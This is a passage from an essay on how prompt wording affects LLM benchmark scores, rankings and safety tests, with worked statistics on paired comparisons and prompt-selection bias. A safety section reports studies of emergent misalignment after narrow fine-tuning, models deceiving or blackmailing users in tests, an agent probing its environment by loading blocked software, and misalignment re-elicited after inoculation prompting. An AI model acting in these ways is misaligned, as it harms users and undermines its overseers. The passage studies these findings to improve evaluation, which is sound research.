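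Adding prompts could halve the error even though prompts account for only 2.7% of the variance, probably because the simulation had a pool of only 200 items. Once the evaluator has run all 200, the selection of items no longer adds error, and the choice of prompt accounts for a large part of the error that remains. An evaluator who could keep adding new items would gain less from adding prompts.

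### How "half" and "2.7%" can both be true

The half that Romanou and colleagues report is a share of the variance in single answers, while Messing's 2.7% is a share of the variance in a mean score. Averaging can change the share considerably. If items and the prompt-item interaction each contribute a variance of 0.1 and nothing else varies, the interaction accounts for half of the variance in single answers. In a mean over 200 items and four prompts, the item term is 0.1/200 = 0.0005 and the interaction term is 0.1/800 = 0.000125, so the interaction's share falls to 20%.

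Averaging therefore explains much of the gap between the two figures, but not all of it. Romanou and colleagues used harsher edits, and their half includes run-to-run noise, which Messing measured separately. Messing's total also includes differences between models, which makes the prompts' share smaller. The 2.7% also applies to a score averaged over four prompts. With only one prompt, the prompt terms would be four times as large and their share would be about 10%.

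In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), 16 models rated transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, and the choice of model and prompt together reliably explained only 15% of the error. Error here means the squared difference between a model's rating of a lesson and a measure of how much the teacher's pupils learned. A prompt could change the ratings considerably and still explain little of this error if all the ratings were far from the measure.

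Unlike the interaction, a prompt main effect makes up a small share of the variance in single answers but a large share of the variance in a score over many items. In the worked example, it accounts for 0.0004 of the total variance of 0.2104 in single answers, or 0.2%, so it would barely show up in a study like Brittlebench. It accounts for 49% of the variance in the score from one prompt on 500 items, and 90% on 5,000 items.

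## What a result from one prompt shows about a model

People rarely want a score for its own sake. They use it to draw a conclusion about the model, with an argument like this:

1. The model scored 80% on a benchmark under prompt P.
2. P is a fair sample of the ways to ask these questions.
3. Therefore the model's ability at this task is about 80%.

Safety testers argue the same way about dispositions. If a model deceived the user in 5% of runs under P, they conclude that it tends to deceive users about 5% of the time. Bad scoring or run-to-run noise can make the first premise false. Even when it is true, the conclusion needs the second premise, which evaluators rarely state.

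A researcher writes the prompt P, copies it from an earlier paper, or tries several prompts and keeps the one that works best, so P isn't drawn at random. Even a random draw would be a sample of one prompt, and adding items to the benchmark doesn't make up for that.

The premise is also incomplete until someone specifies which ways of asking count. It is trivially true for a company that will use only P. A claim about a model's ability has to cover other natural wordings of the same task, and a claim that a model is safe has to cover whatever users might type, including wordings no tester would think of.

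"Ability" is ambiguous too, because a model can solve a problem under one wording and fail it under another. *The Wording Effect* (2026) reworded the problems in three benchmarks and tested eight models on them. On average, the share of problems that a model solved under at least one wording was 74.7 percentage points higher than the share it solved under every wording. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of GSM8K problems with the original wording, but the share it solved under every wording was below 40%.

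That second figure, the share of problems solved under every wording, measures reliability, and it falls as the tester adds wordings. If a model has a 93.4% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will solve only about 38% of the problems in all 14 attempts. The second figure therefore doesn't show that 93.4% was a bad estimate of Phi-4's average.

Counting a problem as solved if the model gets it right under at least one wording is closer to what people mean when they say a model can do something. This measure is reasonable for problems with a written numerical answer, because a model seldom guesses the right number. It is nearly worthless for multiple-choice questions, because a model that guessed at random on each of many wordings would score close to 100%.

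### When a ranking survives a change of prompt

A ranking can be right even if every score in it is wrong. Write the score of model $m$ under prompt $p$ as

$$s_{mp} = a_m + b_p + c_{mp}$$

where $a_m$ is the model's average over all prompts, $b_p$ is how much prompt $p$ raises or lowers the scores of all models alike, and $c_{mp}$ is the extra effect of that prompt on that model. The difference between models $m$ and $k$ is then

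$$s_{mp} - s_{kp} = (a_m - a_k) + (c_{mp} - c_{kp})$$

The shared effect $b_p$ cancels out, so a prompt can lower every model's score by ten points without changing their ranking. It reverses the order of two models only if its extra effects on the individual models favour the weaker one by more than the true gap between them.

Suppose the extra effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, so that the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. A single prompt would then put the wrong model first 36% of the time if the true gap were 1 point, 4% of the time if it were 5 points, and about once in 5,000 times if it were 10. Models with similar true scores should therefore change places often, so a study adds little by showing that they do. It would be more serious if a weak model regularly overtook a strong one.

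In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) tested 11 open models from the Llama 2 era on MMLU and reported that small changes to the test moved models by as many as eight places in the ranking. In one experiment, they shuffled the answer options on three subjects, about 300 questions in all. Yi 6B fell from third place to ninth, and Llama 2 13B Chat rose from joint ninth to fifth, while the two best models kept their places. By the reported scores, 12 of the 55 pairs of models changed order. But the other nine models had started within 12 points of one another, and each point represented only about three questions, so chance could account for some of the movement.

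They also found that moving every correct answer in MMLU to option A took Llama 2 7B from last place to first. Its score rose from 41.8% to 66.4%, just ahead of Yi 34B, which is about five times its size. With every correct answer at D, it scored 23.4%. Llama 2 7B evidently tended to choose A, which raised its score on this version of the test. Each question still had the same correct answer, but ordinary benchmarks don't put all their answers in one position, so this prompt is not representative of the ways a model would normally be tested.

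The ranking barely changed after edits that evaluators make without thinking, such as ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", or leaving out the name of the subject. Replacing the demonstrations with trivial ones, or with questions from another subject, didn't change it drastically either.

### Large drops in score, small changes in rank

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 newer models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They had Llama 3.3 70B write two new versions each of three benchmarks, MMLU, SQuAD (questions about a passage) and AMEGA (clinical cases with free-text answers). One version replaced words with synonyms, and the other changed the sentence structure, for instance from active to passive.

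On MMLU, the synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 points and the new sentence structures by 1.6. The models' rankings barely changed, with a Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings of 0.98 for synonyms and 0.99 for structure. Most of the drop was shared across models. With synonyms, 19 of the 23 models lost between 7.0 and 10.2 points, and the other four were the lowest scorers, which had less accuracy to lose. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) likewise found that paraphrasing questions left rankings largely intact but exposed weaknesses in the models.

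Some of the 7.7-point drop probably came from questions that were damaged by rewording. In one item about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Only the first phrase is the name of Maslow's theory, so a student who had learned the theory could fail to recognise the reworded answer. The drop is therefore weak evidence for Kostić and colleagues' conclusion that the models rely on surface wording. But every model answered the same damaged questions, which is why the ranking could hold despite them.

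The rankings on SQuAD and AMEGA were less stable, with taus between 0.87 and 0.93, and Kostić and colleagues call such leaderboards brittle. They cite GPT-4.1 nano, which fell from eighth to twelfth on SQuAD after the synonym edit. The four models that passed it had similar scores. Under one of SQuAD's scoring methods, which gives partial credit for paraphrased answers, they started at most 0.4 points behind it and finished at most 0.5 points ahead.

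### Six ways to ask for an alien

In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) found larger changes among current models. They asked ten models to describe a creature from another planet, and three LLM judges counted how many of ten features, such as symmetry or locomotion, differed from those of animals on Earth. They repeated the test with five rewordings of the prompt. The rank correlation between the models' scores under two wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75, and only one of the 15 pairs reached 0.9, their threshold for a stable ranking.

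The original prompt was "Imagine a creature that lives on an alien planet. Describe it in detail." One of the rewordings began "Envision a creature found on an alien world". These are the average scores out of 10, with ranks in brackets:

| Model | "Imagine" | "Envision" |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 6.88 (1) | 6.50 (1) |
| Mistral Large 4 | 5.16 (2) | 5.27 (2) |
| Grok 4.7 | 4.56 (3) | 5.10 (3) |
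| Qwen3.8 27B | 4.54 (4) | 3.47 (9) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.26 (5) | 3.93 (8) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.99 (6) | 4.90 (4) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.20 (7) | 4.13 (6) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.18 (8) | 4.03 (7) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.07 (9) | 4.27 (5) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.16 (10) | 1.80 (10) |

The top three models and the last one kept their places, but the order of the six in between changed a lot. Some of that is noise, because each model answered the reworded prompt only ten times. Qwen's average fell by 1.1, but its answers to the original prompt varied so much that the change has a standard error of about 0.8, so the fall could easily be chance. GPT-6 Astra's answers varied less, and its rise of 1.2 is about three standard errors. That is harder to attribute to chance, even allowing that it is one of the largest changes in the table. But the rise put it ahead of Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude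 by at most 0.34 points, so the order of those four under the new wording means little.

Another rewording asked for an "organism" on "a planet other than Earth", and the average score rose from 4.1 to 6.5. This edit arguably changed the task, because "creature" suggests an animal, whereas an organism can be a plant or a microbe, with no legs or head to describe. The ranking of the models still correlated at 0.88 with the original ranking, so this rewording too mostly shifted all the models' scores together.

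### Counting words

Stronger evidence that models far apart in a ranking can swap positions comes from a narrow task. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer short questions in an exact number of words, and a program counted the words. They kept the requirement the same but varied its wording, for example from "Answer using exactly eight words" to "Use no word count except eight."

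Under the second wording, 13 of 54 pairs of models changed order. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth, below DeepSeek V4 Pro, which rose from seventh to third. Under the wording "Avoid using any number of words other than eight", Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from sixth to eleventh and last. Each model gave 300 answers per wording. When Zhan and colleagues ran the plain wording a second time, average compliance was 49.2%, against 49.5% the first time, so noise probably doesn't explain the overall differences between wordings.

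Nine models obeyed "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly eight" 36.7% of the time and the plain version 54.9% of the time, though both are ordinary English. A defender of one-prompt rankings could fairly object to a wording like "Use no word count except eight", which nobody writes, but not to this one. The models had to answer within 120 tokens, and GPT-5.5 ran without reasoning. A model that can draft an answer and count the words before replying might depend less on the wording.

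All these results are easier to compare when converted to the share of pairs that changed order. Two unrelated rankings would differ on 50% of pairs.

| Study and edit | Models | Pairs that changed order |
|---|---|---|
| Kostić and colleagues, MMLU, synonyms or sentence structure | 23 | about 1% or less |
| Kostić and colleagues, SQuAD and AMEGA, the same edits | 23 | 4% to 7% |
| Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, five rewordings against the original | 10 | 2% to 24% |
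| Zhan and colleagues, avoidance and exclusion wordings | 11 | 7% to 24% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues, shuffled options on three subjects | 11 | 22% |

The most stable ranking comes from the test with the most questions, nearly 16,000, where the models' accuracy varies widely, from 13% to 86%. Less stable rankings come from tests that are small, compare closely matched models, or measure a single narrow skill. Brittlebench's frequent but mostly modest rank changes fit this pattern. The comparison of 12 open models, in which any of four could come first, is a partial exception because the scoring method changed along with the prompt and some replies may have been unreadable.

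A ranking from one natural prompt can usually separate strong models from weak ones on a broad benchmark. When two models score a point apart, though, it can't show which is better, and on a test of a narrow skill, even a gap of several places in the ranking may depend on the prompt's wording.

### Safety findings

Some safety tests use far fewer prompts than benchmarks do. The original test for emergent misalignment, for example, had only eight questions. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

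Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used 822 prompts from real users instead, and found that the harmfulness of the model's answers depended heavily on the prompt. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal vectors for each test prompt and measured how far these were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the prompts that had been closest to that average got the most harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data.

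That correlation somewhat overstates how closely distance tracks harmfulness. Li, Dai and colleagues computed it on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and they report the layer of the model where it was strongest. They had also kept only prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. But if distance matters even roughly this much, a misalignment rate from eight questions depends on how close those eight happen to be to the training data, and another eight could give a much higher or lower rate for the same model. Li, Dai and colleagues also paraphrased the prompts and appended random tokens to them. Distance alone didn't predict how these edits changed the harmfulness of the answers, but a more detailed measure based on the same internal vectors predicted the changes fairly well.

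*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that the rate depends on the judge and on the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. Two models with similar rates could misbehave in different ways, and a low overall rate could hide a large change in one kind of behaviour.

### An agent that asks for instructions, or doesn't

Agents, models that take actions with tools, can be just as sensitive to a single instruction. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models a folder of public-service records, such as a city's budget proposals, and an open instruction such as "Do what you want." They recorded whether each agent wrote anything useful and whether its reasoning included a statement that it needed an instruction.

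For two small models, they also tried rewordings, with ten runs of each. In the education scenario, Qwen2.5-7B stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt. The two rewordings were "Do whatever you would like to do." and "It is entirely up to you what you do." With one of them the figure was 0%, and with the other it was 100%. If the runs were independent, chance would almost never produce none out of ten for one wording and ten out of ten for the other. (A program detected the statements by matching phrases, so part of the difference could lie in how Qwen put its reasoning and not in what it decided.)

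In an earlier test without the records, rewording also changed how often one model probed the limits of its environment, for example by trying to load blocked software. The rate fell from about three times per run to almost never. A tester who used only one of these wordings would have concluded either that the model did this regularly or that it almost never did.

Another of Kozachek and Srivastava's results suggests that a difference between prompts may not be due to their wording. In the governance scenario, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a file or set itself a task in 8 of 15 runs (53%) with the original prompt and in 80% to 100% of runs with two rewordings. But when they later repeated the original prompt with the same random seeds, the model did so in all 15 runs, a larger difference than chance usually produces. Something other than the wording, such as a change at the company that served the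 model, may have raised the rate, and it could have raised the rates for the rewordings too.

The kind of outcome changed less than how often it occurred. Across wordings and scenarios, the files that Llama wrote contained only empty boilerplate, while Qwen wrote few files and no boilerplate. Kozachek and Srivastava therefore stand by their claims about kinds of outcome but treat the rates for individual models as specific to the exact prompts.

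### A rate that did not move

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found no reliable effect of rewording. Their test, ProtectionBench, describes situations in which a person or animal is in little danger but an object is about to be damaged. In one, a healthy dog stands in five centimetres of water next to an e-book reader that has just fallen in. The model has to choose which to deal with first. Four human raters always chose the object, while the models often chose the person or animal.

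To check whether this depended on wording, Li, Chen and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash paraphrase each prompt once. Of the 285 paraphrases, they kept the 262 that two other models accepted as equivalent, and ran each of them four times. The table shows how often four models chose the person or animal:

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −6.3 to +0.3 |
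| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | −4.8 to +9.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −5.6 to +3.8 |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −22.3 to +9.8 |

All the intervals include zero, but the one for Jev is too wide to rule out a large effect. Li, Chen and colleagues point out that the result doesn't show that arbitrary rewording has no effect. The paraphrases also had to keep the two possible actions in their original order, so the test didn't measure the effect of swapping them.

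This result is compatible with the large swings in *Read and Ignore*, because the two studies changed different numbers of prompts. Kozachek and Srivastava's agents all received the same short instruction, so any effect of its wording applied to every run. The ProtectionBench check used 262 prompts, each with its own paraphrase, so the effects of wording can cancel out. If each paraphrase moved the rate for its prompt by 20 points up or down at random, the overall rate would typically move by only 20/√262 ≈ 1.2 points. We would therefore expect a steady overall rate even if individual decisions depended a good deal on wording. This averaging is a good reason to use many different prompts when measuring how often a model makes this choice across such situations.

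### Existence, frequency and absence

One reply to all these doubts is that a behaviour seen under one natural wording is still a real finding. If a model blackmails someone in a test, it doesn't stop having done so because it behaves well after a synonym is swapped in. The reply is right, but it supports only one of three claims that people make from such a test. Let $r(p)$ be the probability of the behaviour under prompt $p$:

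| Claim | What has to be true | What one prompt can do |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour occurs | $r(p) > 0$ for some natural prompt | prove it with a single clear case |
| It occurs at a certain rate | the average of $r(p)$ over the relevant prompts has that value | measure $r$ for one prompt |
| It doesn't occur | $r(p) = 0$ for every relevant prompt | disprove it, but never prove it |

A single prompt can show that a model sometimes behaves a certain way, even if the tester had to search for that prompt. A tester who tries 500 wordings and finds one that leads the model to deceive a user has found a real case of deception, provided that the prompt doesn't ask for it. The result from that wording can't be used to estimate how often the model deceives users, because the tester picked the wording for its result.

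The case does have to be clear. If an LLM judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100, then 1,000 runs of a harmless model will produce about ten apparent cases, so someone has to read the flagged replies. In Li, Dai and colleagues' study, the judge's harmfulness scores had a rank correlation of only 0.60 with human scores. Some findings are only differences in rates, for instance that a model flatters users more when they mention their expertise, and no single reply can establish such a difference. If a tester tried 20 such framings and reported the one with the largest difference, chance could have produced that result.

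Whether one case is enough evidence also depends on what the tester claims. One example can show that the model deceived a user in a particular situation. Calling the model deceptive is a broader claim, because it attributes a disposition that should appear across a range of situations. If the deception disappears under most rewordings, the broader claim is wrong, or at least needs a condition attached. The narrower claim can still matter a great deal, since a product with millions of users will receive the troublesome wording sooner or later.

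Claims that a model never does something are the hardest to support. If a behaviour never appears in $R$ independent runs of a prompt, its rate under that prompt is below about $3/R$ with 95% confidence. So 300 runs without the behaviour put its rate below about 1% for that prompt, but set no limit for any other. Running 300 different prompts once each is more informative. If the tester drew them at random from what users send and none led to the behaviour, its average rate over all such prompts is below about 1%, with the same confidence.

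Even a test of many random prompts can miss a rare trigger. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 always produces the behaviour and the others never do. A test of 300 random prompts has a 74% chance of containing no triggers, but a service that handles a million prompts a day would receive about 1,000 triggers daily.

Training can make this problem worse by removing a behaviour only on the prompts that testers use. Inoculation prompting, a method against emergent misalignment, adds an instruction during fine-tuning that explicitly asks for the bad behaviour, in the hope that the model won't show it without the instruction. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which this method and two others lowered misalignment on standard tests, but cues in the prompt could still bring it back. The paper reports that prompts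 tended to bring it back more strongly when the model's internal vectors for them were closer to its vectors for the training instruction. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity between the texts did. A tester who knows how a model was trained could use it to choose prompts that are more likely than random ones to expose the remaining misalignment.

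## Testing whether one prompt is better than another

Most people who edit a prompt have one that works fairly well, and they want to know whether to keep a change to one sentence, not to measure the model's ability. Suppose that the model gets 160 of 200 items right with prompt A and 152 with prompt B. A's lead of 4 percentage points could be luck.

### Counting the items that changed

To find out, the evaluator runs both prompts on the same items and compares the marks item by item, which is called a paired comparison:

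| | Right under B | Wrong under B |
|---|---|---|
| Right under A | 134 | 26 |
| Wrong under A | 18 | 22 |

On 156 items the two prompts got the same mark, so those items can't favour either. The whole lead comes from the other 44. If $n_A$ items are right only under A and $n_B$ only under B, out of $n$, the lead is $(n_A - n_B)/n$ and its standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{n_A+n_B}{n} - \left(\frac{n_A-n_B}{n}\right)^2\right]} = \sqrt{\frac{0.22 - 0.0016}{200}} \approx 0.033$$

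Prompt A leads by 4 points with a standard error of 3.3, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.5 to 10.5 points. The interval includes zero, so the lead may be due to chance.

There is also a way to check this without the formula. If the prompts were equally good, each of the 44 items would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 26 to 18 turns up in about 29% of such series of 44 tosses. (Statisticians call this McNemar's test.)

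The same 4-point lead would be much stronger evidence if fewer items had different results under the two prompts. If 9 items were right only under A and 1 only under B, the standard error would be 1.6 points, and a split that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. An evaluator who looks only at the two scores can't tell these cases apart. Treating the scores as if they came from separate sets of items would give a standard error of 4.1 points in both cases.

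If switching prompts continues to change the result on 22% of items, you need about 520 items before the confidence interval for a 4-point lead excludes zero. Many people who tune prompts by hand use far fewer.

In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) counted the correct answers gained and lost after an automatic optimiser rewrote prompts for two small OpenAI models. On 393 MMLU questions from six subjects, with a separate prompt for each subject, GPT-4o mini gained 31 correct answers and lost 23, a net gain of 8. If gains and losses were equally likely, 54 changes would split at least this unevenly about a third of the time. On a test of following instructions, GPT-4.1 mini gained 12 correct answers and lost 2, which is good evidence of an improvement, although the test had only 42 items.

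Some of those marks might have changed on a second run of the old prompt. To reduce this noise, the evaluator can run each prompt several times, work out how often the model got each item right under A and under B, and take the difference for each item. The standard error of the lead is the standard deviation of these differences divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is still the number of items, not the number of runs.

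### Rude and polite prompts

In *Mind Your Tone*, a widely reported study of prompt wording, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) had ChatGPT write 50 multiple-choice questions with an answer key, then put polite or rude phrases in front of them. The very polite phrases included "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and the very rude ones included "Hey gofer, figure this out." Over ten runs, GPT-4o averaged 80.8% with the very polite phrases and 84.8% with the very rude ones. Using the number of runs as the sample size in a paired t-test, they found significant differences between 8 of the 10 pairs of tones.

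The test paired runs rather than questions, though, so it shows only that the gap would probably reappear if someone asked GPT-4o the same 50 questions again. It doesn't show whether the gap would appear on other questions, and a 4-point gap on 50 questions is a difference of only two questions. If rudeness had corrected exactly two answers and changed nothing else, that would be like two coin tosses landing the same way, which happens half the time. Even a thousand runs on the same questions wouldn't have strengthened the evidence that the gap extends to others.

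The gap nearly disappeared even on the original questions. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026), a longer paper with the same main title, reports a February 2026 repeat in which GPT-4o scored 82.2% with very polite phrases and 82.6% with very rude ones. It scored 80.4% with no added phrase, the lowest of the five conditions, though that condition had ranked third before.

Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, used the better design. They gave GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout 1,446 questions from six subjects, ran each ten times, averaged the runs, and computed confidence intervals over questions. Four of the 54 comparisons between tones were significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. The very rude prompt scored lower in three of those four, and in 27 of the 36 comparisons that involved it, so rudeness may lower scores slightly.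 But those 36 comparisons are not independent, because each very rude score is used in two of them.

A change of prompt can barely affect the average score and still have large effects on single questions. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times per prompt. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". Switching between these two changed GPT-4o's accuracy on one question by 61 percentage points, and on another by 63 points in the opposite direction. Over all the questions, the effects nearly cancelled out.

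These were the most extreme of 198 questions, but with 100 runs each, run-to-run noise is unlikely to explain gaps that large. The effect of the wording depends on the question (a prompt-item interaction), so a prompt writer can't exploit it without knowing in advance which wording works better for which questions.

The measured effect of an edit can also depend on how often the model must answer a question correctly for it to count as right. When Meincke and colleagues removed an instruction about how to phrase the answer, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right in all 100 runs fell by 8.6 percentage points, but the share it got right in most runs barely changed. The instruction therefore seems to have made GPT-4o more consistent without changing which answer it usually gave.

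### A wording and an idea

*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) distinguishes prompt engineering, which tunes a prompt for one model and task, from prompt science, which makes general claims that experiments could refute. A paired comparison on one benchmark is enough for prompt engineering. Testing a general claim, such as that instructions work better at the end of a prompt than at the start, requires trying several instructions in both positions on several tasks and models.

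Suppose someone moves an instruction to the end of a prompt and the score rises by 4 points, measured on so many items that the standard error is negligible. They then repeat the test with four other wordings of the instruction, and the changes are +1, −2, +3 and −1 points. The average over the five wordings is +1, and the 95% interval, computed over wordings, runs from about −2 to +4. The edit helped the first prompt, but the test doesn't show that moving the instruction to the end helps in general. More items wouldn't help, because the uncertainty comes from having only five wordings. Testing on only a few tasks or models creates the same problem. The best orders of demonstrations often failed to carry over to another model or benchmark.

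Two further experiments on tone show how much the choice of wording can matter. In their second paper, Dobariya and Kumar also tested seven tones, from flattery to threats, on 570 MMLU questions. Two months later, Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, used 570 MMLU questions and the same four models again, but wrote new phrases for each tone and asked for step-by-step reasoning. These were the best and worst tones:

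| Model | Best, May 2026 | Worst, May 2026 | Best, July 2026 | Worst, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | neutral, 81.3% | threatening, 79.3% | rude, 89.0% | neutral, 87.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | neutral, 82.4% | threatening, 71.2% | very rude, 87.0% | polite, 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | threatening, 90.7% | neutral, 89.4% | neutral, 90.1% | rude, 87.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | polite, 73.0% | flattering, 60.5% | neutral, 88.2% | rude, 85.3% |

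No model did best with the same tone in both experiments. The neutral prompt went from best to worst for GPT-4o, and from worst to best for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The large spreads in the first experiment, 11 points for GPT-5 nano and 12 for Flash Lite, shrank to 1 and 3 in the second. Reasoning may have made the scores more stable, but the phrases changed too, so we can't tell from these two experiments.

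The labels also meant different things in May and July. In May, "neutral" meant no added phrase, but in July it meant a 20-word instruction to provide the letter of the correct option. July's rude phrase was "Do not waste my time or give any extra text", followed by an order to answer immediately. Besides being rude, this is a request for a short answer and conflicts with the instruction to reason step by step.

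*Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, a Fortune article by Quiroz-Gutierrez from November 2026, quotes Kumar as saying that rude and threatening language leads to shorter replies. GPT-4o's replies were shortest with the rude phrase, averaging 223 tokens compared with 291 with flattery. But the rude phrase also asks for brevity, which could explain the difference on its own. Testing a polite phrase that asks for brevity and an insult that doesn't would separate the two explanations. The pattern also doesn't hold for every model, since Flash Lite's replies were 35% longer with the rude phrase than with the neutral one.

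### When a technique meets a longer prompt

An edit can work well in a short test prompt and fail in the prompt people actually use. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, studied this with a single question, whether someone who wants their car washed should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but many models recommended walking.

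In an earlier study, Jo had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered correctly without further instructions. It was right in 17 of 20 runs with a ten-line prompt that told it to work through the situation, task, action and result (STAR) before answering. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 runs with the same prompt.

Jo then put the scheme into the prompt of InterviewMate, a program that coaches people for job interviews. This prompt had grown to more than 60 lines. Sonnet 4.6 was now right in 0 of 20 runs with one user's profile filled in and 6 of 20 with another's.

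Jo's explanation is that lines such as "Lead with specifics" made the model answer before reasoning. In one reply from a separate manual test, the model first recommended walking, then worked through the four steps, noticed that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving.

That reply fits the explanation, but the long prompt differed from the short one in dozens of ways, and Jo didn't test the long prompt with only the suspected lines removed. The study also doesn't report how Sonnet 4.6 did without STAR, so its 100% may be partly due to the model being better at the question. Running one question 100 times measures how reliably the model answers that question, not whether STAR helps with others. Even so, the technique failed in the product it was meant for, and only a test with the complete prompt revealed this.

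### Picking the best of many

People rarely stop at two prompts. They try a dozen and keep the one with the highest score, which will usually be too high.

Imagine 24 prompts that are all equally good, each with a true accuracy of 80%. Their measured scores differ only by chance, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of 24 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.95 standard deviations above the middle, so the winner will score about 85.8%. It looks 5.8 points better than it is, although there was nothing to choose between the prompts. The overstatement grows with the number of candidates:

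| Equally good prompts tried | Average overstatement of the winner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 4.6 points |
| 24 | 5.8 points |
| 100 | 7.5 points |

Scoring all the prompts on the same items reduces this overestimate. If the benchmark happens to contain easy questions, every prompt's score rises and none gains an advantage. Only errors that differ between prompts, namely the interaction and the run-to-run noise, can help one prompt win. In the earlier example with 500 items and one prompt, the items contributed 300 of the 420 millionths of variance that came from chance, and these errors contributed the other 120. If the same proportion holds here, the part that differs between prompts has a standard deviation of $3\sqrt{120/420} \approx 1.6$ points, and the winner of 24 looks about 3.1 points too good instead of 5.8.

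Scoring the winning prompt on a fresh set of test items removes the remaining bias. Its luck on the old items doesn't carry over to new ones, so its expected score on them is its true accuracy. This works only if the test items play no part in choosing the prompt. An evaluator who runs the five best prompts on the test items and keeps the highest scorer has used those items for selection too.

In practice some prompts are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the true differences between prompts are as large as the chance errors in their scores, the winner will keep about half of its lead over the average prompt when tested on new items. The search is still worthwhile, but the winning score overstates how well the prompt will do on new items.

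### Prompts written by an optimiser

Automatic prompt optimisers make this problem worse because they try many versions and also read the items. In a typical design, one model repeatedly rewrites the prompt based on another model's mistakes. The optimiser then keeps the version that scored best on a validation set, a group of items reserved for choosing between versions.

Mitra and Mahmud's optimiser changed 17 prompts, which gained an average of 7.9 points on the validation items and 5.2 on test items withheld from the optimiser. Twelve of the prompts improved on the validation items, but three of those twelve got worse on the test items. When Mitra and Mahmud gave the optimiser the test items, accuracy on them was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when those items were withheld.

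Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, found a wider gap between the gain on validation tasks and the gain on other tasks. They optimised the prompts of an agent built on GPT-5.4 that searches documents and writes reports with citations, which were scored from 0 to 1. The best version raised the score from 0.672 to 0.874 on the 24 validation tasks, but only from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 tasks about other topics. The second gain was less than half the first, though its 95% interval, 0.051 to 0.107, excludes zero. The score rose on 287 of the 500 tasks and fell on 147.

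Nearly half of the winning prompt was an answer key for the training tasks. These answers are unlikely to have inflated the validation score, because the validation tasks covered other topics and the key didn't raise the score even on the questions it answered. Lumer and colleagues therefore attribute the gap to selecting the prompt on a small sample with an inconsistent LLM judge.

Twenty-four items are too few to choose between prompts of similar quality. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two optimised prompts each scored 16 out of 24 on the development set, but their scores differed by ten items on a test set of 120.

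A good test set can rule out a lucky score only for items like the ones it contains. *TextReg* (2026) describes optimised prompts that hold up on new items from the same source but do worse on harder or slightly different tasks. These prompts have often grown longer and collected narrow instructions that suit particular examples. If a company's customers ask different questions next year, this year's test set won't show whether the prompt handles them well.

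### Predicting which prompts will be steady

Evaluators could avoid a lot of testing if they could tell in advance which prompts are fragile. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of fragility in 132,000 prompts. These were 12,000 instructions, such as requests for code or stories, plus ten variants of each written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Alibaba's Qwen-plus answered all of them, and an LLM judge, Grok 4 Fast, scored the answers from 1 to 100.

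For each instruction, they then computed the average mark over the eleven versions and the standard deviation. The two were closely related:

$$\text{average} = 93.6 - 1.08 \times \text{standard deviation}, \qquad R^2 = 0.70$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law: prompts that do better on average are also steadier.

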